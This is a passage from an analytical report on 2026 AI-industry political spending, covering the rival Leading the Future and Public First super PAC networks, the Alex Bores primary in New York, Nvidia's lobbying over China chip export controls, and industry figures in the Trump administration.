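Both networks favour some regulation, including rules to protect children online. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that they differ most on whether federal law should preempt state laws, though their positions overlap even there. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future wants a broad national framework but denies that his group opposes state laws as such. The group supports the weaker version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor negotiated. Carson has fought attempts to override state laws, but he calls preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress first passes a comprehensive law.

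Leading the Future and Public First disagree mainly about what a federal AI law would have to contain before states gave up their own. Leading the Future emphasises light rules and competition with China. Anthropic, though it doesn't speak for Public First, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims and to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

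Other groups joined in on a smaller scale. Meta funds super PACs that work on AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both support another for California's legislative races. David Sacks supports Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score members of Congress on their loyalty to Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Unions and tech workers formed the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules but objects to billionaires fighting over elections.

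### Hidden donors and hidden payments

Critics accuse Leading the Future of hiding where its money goes. It has routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of the filings. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. A super PAC must report whom it pays and for what, but if it pays a new company that then pays consultants and television stations, the public may see only the new company's name. In May, Bloomberg (2026) reported on a complaint about the network's spending. The super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they had followed the law.

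The complaint against Public First is about where its money comes from. Both networks can also use a disclosure gap that NOTUS describes. A nonprofit may run advertisements that praise or criticise a named candidate and, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", report only its total income to the tax authorities once a year.

The Campaign Legal Center proposes stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates. Requiring groups to name their original donors would reveal more about Public First, while requiring them to name the final recipients of their payments would reveal more about Leading the Future.

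### The early primaries

By Sledge's count, Leading the Future and Public First together put $50.7 million into the primaries. At first, almost all the candidates they backed won. By the end of June, 25 of Leading the Future's 26 candidates in completed primaries had won, as had 10 of Public First's 11 (CNBC).

In Texas, Leading the Future supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk, and Gober won the Republican nomination for an open House seat. Public First also spent heavily on Republican House primaries there. In Illinois, Leading the Future helped the former congresswoman Melissa Bean win a Democratic nomination. It also backed Jesse Jackson Jr., another former member of Congress, who was its only candidate to lose. In North Carolina, Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who won renomination.

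These results are weak evidence that the money worked. Foushee already held her seat, and incumbents seldom lose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, says AI super PACs usually back incumbents. In Illinois, a group aligned with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other candidate, more than the $8.2 million Think Big had spent nationwide by late May, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026).

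Like Fairshake, Leading the Future often advertised on subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another called Gober a "MAGA warrior". The network wanted both men in Congress for their views on AI, or at least their goodwill, and told each party's voters what they probably wanted to hear.

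### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan for the seat of retiring Representative Jerrold Nadler. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future made him its first target the following month.

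Think Big's early advertisements attacked state AI laws such as the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation. By January it was attacking Bores over his former job at Palantir, although its network takes money from a Palantir co-founder. City & State (2026) reports that Think Big spent $326,000 on an advertisement accusing him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. His campaign called this false and defamatory, and Bores says he left Palantir because of its immigration work.

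Several groups then came to his defence:

| Group | Main source of money | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1–8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | For Bores | $12–15 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | Initially one Anthropic employee | For Bores | $1–4 million |
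| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and tech workers | For Bores | Pledged $250,000 |

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million, mostly because they cover different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks, and subtracting Think Big's spending leaves about $13 million for Public First. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts Public First's share at roughly $12 million. Stan's figure is about $15 million, which may include Dream NYC's spending.

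On the day of the vote, *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that tech-funded groups had spent $19.4 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. The table's figure for Dream NYC is the $19.4 million minus the amounts for Public First and Larsen. The highest total, more than $29 million, comes from WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) and covers all AI and tech groups. On every count, Bores's supporters in the industry outspent his opponents in the industry, by at least 1.5 to one between the two networks alone and by more than two to one with the other groups included.

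He lost anyway. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second.

### Polls and timing

In March each network published a poll favorable to its side. Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's poll had Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, behind Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, at 23%. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that a third poll, for the rival candidate George Conway, also had Bores at 11%. Lasher led in none of the three polls, although he was already the favorite in prediction markets. On 21 May an Emerson College poll found Bores and Lasher about level.

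The attack seems to have helped Bores at first. Within weeks, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that becoming the industry's first enemy had given him a boost. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours regulation, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The Democratic strategist Liz Smith, who has less of a stake in the argument, also said few people knew him before then.

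Most of the money supporting Bores came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported on 10 June that it had spent $3.9 million on the race. If its final total was $12 million or more, it spent at least two-thirds of that in the last two weeks. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him around the start of June, so he had drawn level with Lasher while the two sides were spending similar amounts. His supporters then spent about $14 million more, Think Big spent $4 million more, and he lost. The late money didn't produce a large swing to him, though he might have lost by more without it.

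### Why this race can't show what money does

Nobody knows what share of the vote Bores would have won if the AI industry had ignored him. Suppose the attacks lowered his share by 4 points, the publicity from being attacked raised it by 6 and the friendly advertisements raised it by 5, for a net gain of 7. The net gain would also be 7 if those figures were 1, 5 and 3. Separating the effects would require many similar races in which the groups spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to the candidates.

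The attacks also prompted spending on the other side. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make an example of candidates like Bores. Much of the $19 million spent in response was therefore an effect of Think Big's $8 million. That money also gave Bores's rivals something to attack. Schlossberg told him he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Lasher had other advantages. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor for whom Lasher had once worked, spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher also had strong connections in New York politics, and many voters cared more about the cost of living, Israel or Trump than about AI.

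Leading the Future gained little in policy from Bores's defeat, whatever caused it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Before the vote, Carson had said of the two candidates, "We win either way." Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its long-term strategy work, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

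### November

The networks became much more cautious after New York. By late October only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. Its final total for the general election was about $10 million, most of it spent in safe seats.

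Its one large bet on a competitive race failed. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, by Stan's figures. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million and listed the other competitive races that AI groups had entered:

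| Race | AI money | Candidate it helped | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million, Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
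| Kansas Senate | $81,000, including Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 in the primary, Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 in the primary, Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 in the primary, Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000, Public First; $977,000 in the primary, You Can Push Back | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

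Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance also spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

Public First did better than Leading the Future in these races, but there were too few to learn much from. It spent its money for Ricketts and Marques before the general election. Its success in Colorado was more substantial because Rutinel had campaigned for AI regulation and defeated a sitting Republican, though he was also a Democrat in a very good year for the party.

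On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

### Backlash, a national swing or badly chosen races

The national swing to the Democrats is the simplest explanation for the November losses. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whether their backers opposed or supported strong regulation. Marques lost a district that had been redrawn to help Republicans. The $81,000 in Kansas was far too little to decide a Senate race. Republicans also lost the Senate races in Ohio and Texas, where the outside money that White lists came from the cryptocurrency industry.

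The electoral effect of a backlash against AI is harder to measure, though opposition to the technology is widespread. In a March poll by NBC News, 57% of voters said that its risks outweighed its benefits, and the Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. If that's right, the backlash contributed to the swing to the Democrats, so the two aren't competing explanations.

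But people can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th. Showing that AI money itself repelled voters would require evidence that Graham did worse than similar Republicans whom no AI group had supported. The nickname that her opponent, Andrews, gave her suggests only that Andrews thought the connection would hurt her.

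The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on data centres directly and had no party label to follow. The results probably overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. The measures also concern a different issue from the networks' dispute. People in the Gallup poll mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons for opposing data centres, and a voter who worries about noise and water may have no opinion on whether a frontier developer should publish a safety framework.

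Poor choice of races explains the outcome in New York better than the outcomes in November. Leading the Future spent $8 million there to defeat one supporter of the RAISE Act, and another supporter won. The district was very liberal, so an attack by Trump's donors was likely to help the candidate it targeted. In the general election, the group mostly chose seats that its candidates were sure to win, as Fairshake often had.

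Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the networks avoided contested races because they had underestimated how much the public hated data centres. They may also have seen little to gain from those races. A group that wants allies in both parties doesn't need either party to win a majority, and Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggest that late persuasion in general elections achieves very little.

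### Brockman and Altman lose confidence

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June, ten days after OpenAI announced that no outside political group represented its views, Brockman sent the company's staff a message saying that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (Stan, 2026) reports that the message became public at the end of September.

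Several groups claim credit for this. Carson says pressure from Public First's super PACs made OpenAI distance itself, and the Guardrails Alliance says pressure from inside and outside the company changed Brockman's mind. Brockman himself points to OpenAI's staff. Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. OpenAI's policy was also changing, and by June the company supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

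In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had good reason to say so, because the super PAC was embarrassing OpenAI whether or not it was effective. Still, it is unusual for a chief executive to call such spending a failure while his company's president is one of the largest donors. Andreessen Horowitz has not similarly backed away from the spending.

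### Did the threat silence legislators?

White and Kovacevich both argue that the attack on Bores was mainly a message to other politicians. If so, defeating him could have been worth $8 million even though Lasher agreed with Bores about AI.

Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat almost immediately, but Leading the Future's statement on the night of the New York primary didn't mention Bores. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on the scale of its campaign against Bores, which gives legislators little reason to fear similar treatment.

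Rival spending weakened the threat further. In the earlier example, the risk of a hostile campaign lowered a senator's chance of re-election by 2 points. If a second network spends twice as much in response, the campaign itself might lower her chance by 3 points instead of 10, and the risk of facing it would lower her chance by only 0.6 points. She may even welcome the attack if it also makes her famous. Kovacevich, however, accuses Carson and his allies of spinning an embarrassing loss.

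Some politicians weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He then criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In Congress, the leading bills became stricter during 2026, while the super PACs were spending. The attack on Bores may have contributed by drawing attention to AI. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Anthropic said that one purpose of its July gift was to draw attention to the issue, so Leading the Future helped its rival in this respect.

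There are also a few signs of caution among politicians. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes the view that for many of them it will be "easier to say nothing". New York's governor began weakening the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future had named Bores as its target and less than a year before her own election. The targeting of Bores may have influenced her, but developers were also lobbying her directly, and California had just enacted a lighter law that she could copy.

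Politicians who keep quiet leave no record, so examples like Fiefia can't show that deterrence was rare. A better test would compare how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after November 2025, in states where the super PACs were active and in states where they weren't. The same comparison could show whether Public First's money has made opponents of regulation more careful. Neither network had obtained the federal law it wanted by the end of November 2026, so there was no statute to examine for capture.

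## Nvidia and the export controls on AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, and it needs a licence from the US government to sell its better ones to China. The president can have those licences granted or refused without asking Congress, so Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the company's case to Donald Trump in person. This was more direct than the approach of super PACs, which spend money on candidates who may later vote on a bill.

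The Biden administration first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 to slow the country's military use of AI. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the government tightened its limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which complied with the new limits. In 2025 Trump and Congress made six decisions that affected Nvidia's sales in China. Two of them concerned chips more powerful than the H20: the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation.

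| Decision in 2025 | Huang's contact with Trump | Relations with China | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: H20 sales need a licence | Dinner at Trump's club days earlier | Both sides raising tariffs | Lost |
| July: H20 sales may resume | White House meeting four days earlier | Truce | Won |
| August: H20 licences, for 15% of revenue | White House meeting two days earlier | Truce, soon extended | Won, at a price |
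| November: no Blackwell sales | Repeated appeals | New one-year truce | Lost |
| December: GAIN AI Act left out of the defence bill | Meeting on 3 December | Truce | Won |
| December: H200 sales allowed, for a 25% share | Same meeting | Truce | Won, at a price |

### The H20

In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million each. NPR reported on 9 April that the administration had then dropped a plan to restrict the H20, after Nvidia promised to invest more in American data centres. On the same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which undercut the appearance that the company had bought the decision. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell.

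Huang argued the controls had failed. In May he said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and given rivals such as Huawei customers and a reason to improve. He wanted Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips so that American technology would remain the world's standard.

Twenty security experts and former officials disagreed in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that July. One of them was Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 was very good at inference, or running a trained model, and that it would help China's military as well as its companies. Anthropic had also been calling for tighter controls. It competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit if they ran short of chips, so its argument needs the same scrutiny as Nvidia's.

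The central question in the dispute is how many chips China could make for itself. If Huawei could replace every chip that Nvidia didn't sell, a ban would cost Nvidia revenue without reducing China's supply. Otherwise, each H20 sold would add to that supply. In June a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Reuters reported the following month that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 new H20s from its manufacturer. The chips differ in power, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Nvidia's sales would have added a lot to China's supply.

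Trump sided with Huang anyway. The administration quietly reversed its policy three months after halting the sales, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down.

Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids fees for export licences. Nvidia had little reason to sue, because after giving the government 15% of $10 billion in sales, it would have kept $8.5 billion that it would otherwise have lost. The payments were not political contributions, because they were to go to the Treasury and not to Trump or his campaign. But they would have done nothing to reduce the security risk of selling the chips to China.

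Nvidia gained less than it had hoped. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and questioned whether it contained a hidden way to control it remotely, which Nvidia denied. Sales were tiny that autumn.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Nvidia's next problem was the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

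Nvidia said the act addressed a problem that did not exist, because it had never kept American customers waiting to serve foreign ones. Anthropic and Microsoft supported the act, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Microsoft and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have been served before Chinese buyers. The act could therefore have served both national security and these companies' own interests.

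On 3 December Huang met Trump, and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He told reporters that the act would harm the United States even more than a Biden-era rule on chip exports that Trump had scrapped. Congressional leaders left the act out of the final defence bill, which they published that weekend. The White House had also opposed the act, and the House had never included it in its own version of the bill, so Huang's meetings may have come too late to matter.

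Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25%. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Also on 8 December, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. A federal prosecutor in Texas said that whoever controlled such chips would control AI, and therefore the future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later compared the sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea.

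In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case and let Nvidia send China no more than half as many chips as it sold at home. The government would collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan. This arrangement avoided the ban on taxing exports.

Chinese demand disappointed Nvidia again. The company said that licences granted in May had attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. Both reports can be true, because a licence does not oblige anyone to buy. Approvals are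 hard for outsiders to count, since the law keeps most licensing information confidential.

### Buying a decision and buying a hearing

Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. The Campaign Legal Center notes that Trump had abandoned the custom of limiting inaugural gifts, and it describes the fundraising as an invitation to bribery. Nvidia later contributed to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, and YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026) puts the company's pledge at $25 million. Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several times as much in 2025.

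A donor buys a decision if the official would have decided differently without the money. She buys a hearing if the money only gets her a meeting with the official, whom she still has to persuade. Since *McDonnell*, American bribery law has forbidden donors to buy decisions but has mostly allowed them to buy hearings.

A hearing can still be very valuable. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get one more easily. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House members from one party who had not yet sponsored the bill. Each email asked for a meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby.

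All the people seeking meetings really had given money to political campaigns, but only some of the offices learned this. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 small groups with similar voting records, seniority and districts, then picked one office at random from each. Those 64 offices received a request from "local campaign donors". The other 127 received the same request from "local constituents". The emails did not say who had received the donations. The results were as follows:

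| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Told "donors" (64 offices) | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 18.8% | 5.5% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 48.4% | 43.3% | 0.26 |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it more than tripled the chance that somebody senior would attend. If 25 groups of donors wanted chip sales to China and 75 groups of other constituents wanted to stop them, senior officials would, at these rates, meet about five of the donor groups and four of the others. An honest official who believed she was hearing from the public would think the public was about evenly divided.

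The experiment involved one organisation and one bill, and its numbers are small. The result for members of Congress themselves rests on a comparison of five meetings with three. The experiment also does not show why offices favoured donors. They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject.

The experiment also does not show that meetings change policy. Only nine of the 191 members later sponsored the bill, in the same proportion in both groups, and Kalla and Broockman consider that too few to draw any conclusions. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. However, cities are legally required to answer such requests, while a congressional office can decline any meeting.

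The experiment applies better to an ordinary company than to Nvidia. Any president would take a call from the head of the world's most valuable company, so Nvidia's gifts probably added little to Huang's access. The gifts also don't explain why he got what he wanted, since Microsoft and Amazon had given to the inauguration and the ballroom too, and they lost the argument over the GAIN AI Act.

Huang seems to have influenced the decisions of 2025 more by arguing his case to officials than by buying their support. The administration restricted the H20 days after the Mar-a-Lago dinner, and it refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips even though Huang kept asking. When officials agreed with him, they repeated his reasons. Lutnick, for example, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Repeating Huang's argument doesn't prove that it was their real motive, but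 we would expect them to repeat it if he had persuaded them or given them a justification.

### Trade, bargaining or persuasion

Huang met or lobbied Trump before both the decisions he lost and the ones he won, so the meetings alone cannot explain the results.

Bargaining with China explains the H20 decisions better than Nvidia's influence does. The restriction came at the height of a tariff war, and the reversal followed talks in Geneva and London in which China agreed to resume exports of the rare-earth magnets that American factories need. Lutnick said publicly that the chips were part of that deal, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called them a negotiating chip. Both men had some reason to prefer this account, since a trade concession sounds better than a favour to a company. Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying the H20 afterwards, which is odd if it had bargained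 for the chip. The Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators had instead asked for access to advanced memory chips.

The trade explanation is weaker for the H200. The two governments had already agreed to their truce in October, and China had not publicly made the H200 a condition of it. Trump said President Xi Jinping had responded positively to the news, but Beijing was slow to let companies buy the chip. This suggests that China did not much want the permission, even if Trump meant it as a concession.

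Trump himself likes deals in which the government takes a share, and in August 2025 he had it take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. This preference explains the form of the two Nvidia deals very well, since no security official had asked for a 15% or 25% share. It also made Trump easier for Nvidia to persuade, because the company could offer the Treasury money in return for permission. YAC News reports that Trump's accounts traded Nvidia shares during the period when he approved the sales, and that the conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents. Nobody has shown that these trades affected his decisions.

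Officials may also have changed their minds on the merits. Bloomberg reported that the White House approved sales of the H200 after concluding that Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. That is a serious argument, but comparable performance does not mean that Huawei could make enough systems. Beijing's attitude to both chips also undermines the claim that sales would keep China dependent. If the Chinese government lets companies buy only what Huawei cannot yet supply, Nvidia fills the gap while Huawei catches up.

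The Blackwell episode is the most useful for separating these explanations. According to the Wall Street Journal, Huang wanted Trump to raise Blackwell sales with Xi at their October summit, and Trump had said he might. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, then advised against it, and Trump ruled out the sales. Trump was just as fond of Huang and of revenue as before, and an offer of Blackwell chips would have been worth more to China than the H20. But this time Trump's senior advisers were united against Huang, whose access worked best when nobody of similar rank was arguing the other side.

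Nvidia's influence therefore seems real but limited. It probably mattered most in the H200 decision, which China's demands do the least to explain. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of intent and action, and there is more of both here than in most alleged cases of capture. Evidence of harm to the public is still missing. If Chinese developers train much stronger models on H200s than they could have trained without them, the case for capture will be good. Very low sales make that less likely, though they are hardly Nvidia's doing.

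### Congress in 2026

Because Trump could grant Nvidia's requests on his own, members of Congress who disagreed tried to limit his discretion. Banks proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and got it into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

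Senators also wanted to add two measures. One, by the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to include location tracking and exporters to report any that went astray. A similar bill had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to none. The other would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and would apply American controls to their companies if those countries refused. China's government denounced all three measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

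Nvidia now had much of the industry on its side. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders on 3 September, arguing that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. This was a reasonable worry given China's earlier accusations about the H20. Roll Call notes that Anthropic was the main exception to the lobbying. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD also asked the administration to remove or soften the chip rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" when Xi visited Washington that month.

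Huang resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He has since testified that he never gave her sensitive information. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates now thought the chip measures were more likely to pass, partly because Huang was so close to Trump.

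Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump had called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. Few companies get such help from a government that regulates them. The help shows how much the administration valued Huang, but it doesn't show that the administration had changed any chip rule for him.

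The same friendship had become a liability in Congress. Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after he had met its Republicans to argue against the GAIN AI Act. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to appear.

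Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that America should always have first access to the most advanced chips, a principle much like the one the GAIN AI Act would have written into law. He also admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the export rules.

That day Scott supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the measures needed to be included in the final defence bill. The scandal may well explain Scott's timing, but it can't explain why the measures were under consideration, because senators had been adding them since July. Culpepper's argument about salience also fits, since Nvidia did well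 while export licensing was a matter for specialists and badly once it became front-page news.

The bill would not affect Nvidia's main gain, because the Commerce Department could still license the H200 case by case. The administration was already refusing to allow sales of Blackwell chips, so the bill's main effect would be to stop Trump from reversing that decision for 18 months, even if Huang lobbied him to. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December, and Trump could still veto it. He vetoed a defence bill once before, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

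## Officials and donors in the Trump administration

Huang had to persuade officials from outside the government. Other parts of the AI industry had former colleagues inside it, because Trump chose investors and technology executives to write much of his AI policy. Three men had the most direct responsibility for it:

| Official | Government post | Work in the industry | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
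| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures | Stepped down in March 2026, then co-chaired the president's science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, after jobs at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter | Announced in June 2026 that he was leaving |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | Managing director of Scale AI, after working for the investor Peter Thiel | Still in office in July 2026 |

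Scale AI prepares the data that companies and the military use to train AI models. Trump picked Ethan Klein as the science office's associate director for technology, according to ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein*. Klein had also worked at Scale AI, and he listed the job in the ethics agreement he filed with the Office of Government Ethics.

Sacks and Krishnan both kept their influence after they left. Reuters reported that Sacks resigned on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had run out. A day earlier, the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) had named the first members of the science council that he now leads with Kratsios. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, counts one scientist on the council and 12 technology executives and investors, including Huang,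 Marc Andreessen and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (*PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence*, 2026). The council can only make recommendations, but its members can make them to the president.

Krishnan left to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). He planned to stay on as an adviser, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*.

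### Sacks's investments and waivers

A federal official commits a crime if he takes part in a government matter that affects his own finances, unless he first sells the assets or obtains a waiver. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. By June 2025 he was also selling his stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). White House waivers allowed him to keep many other investments while he worked on cryptocurrency and AI policy.

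The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that David Sacks still held in late 2025, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* quotes the newspaper's complaint that his filings did not disclose the value of his remaining stakes. Without those values, nobody can judge how serious the conflict was. The 449 stakes would be worth about $4.5 million if they averaged $10,000 each, which matters little to a billionaire, but $449 million if they averaged $1 million.

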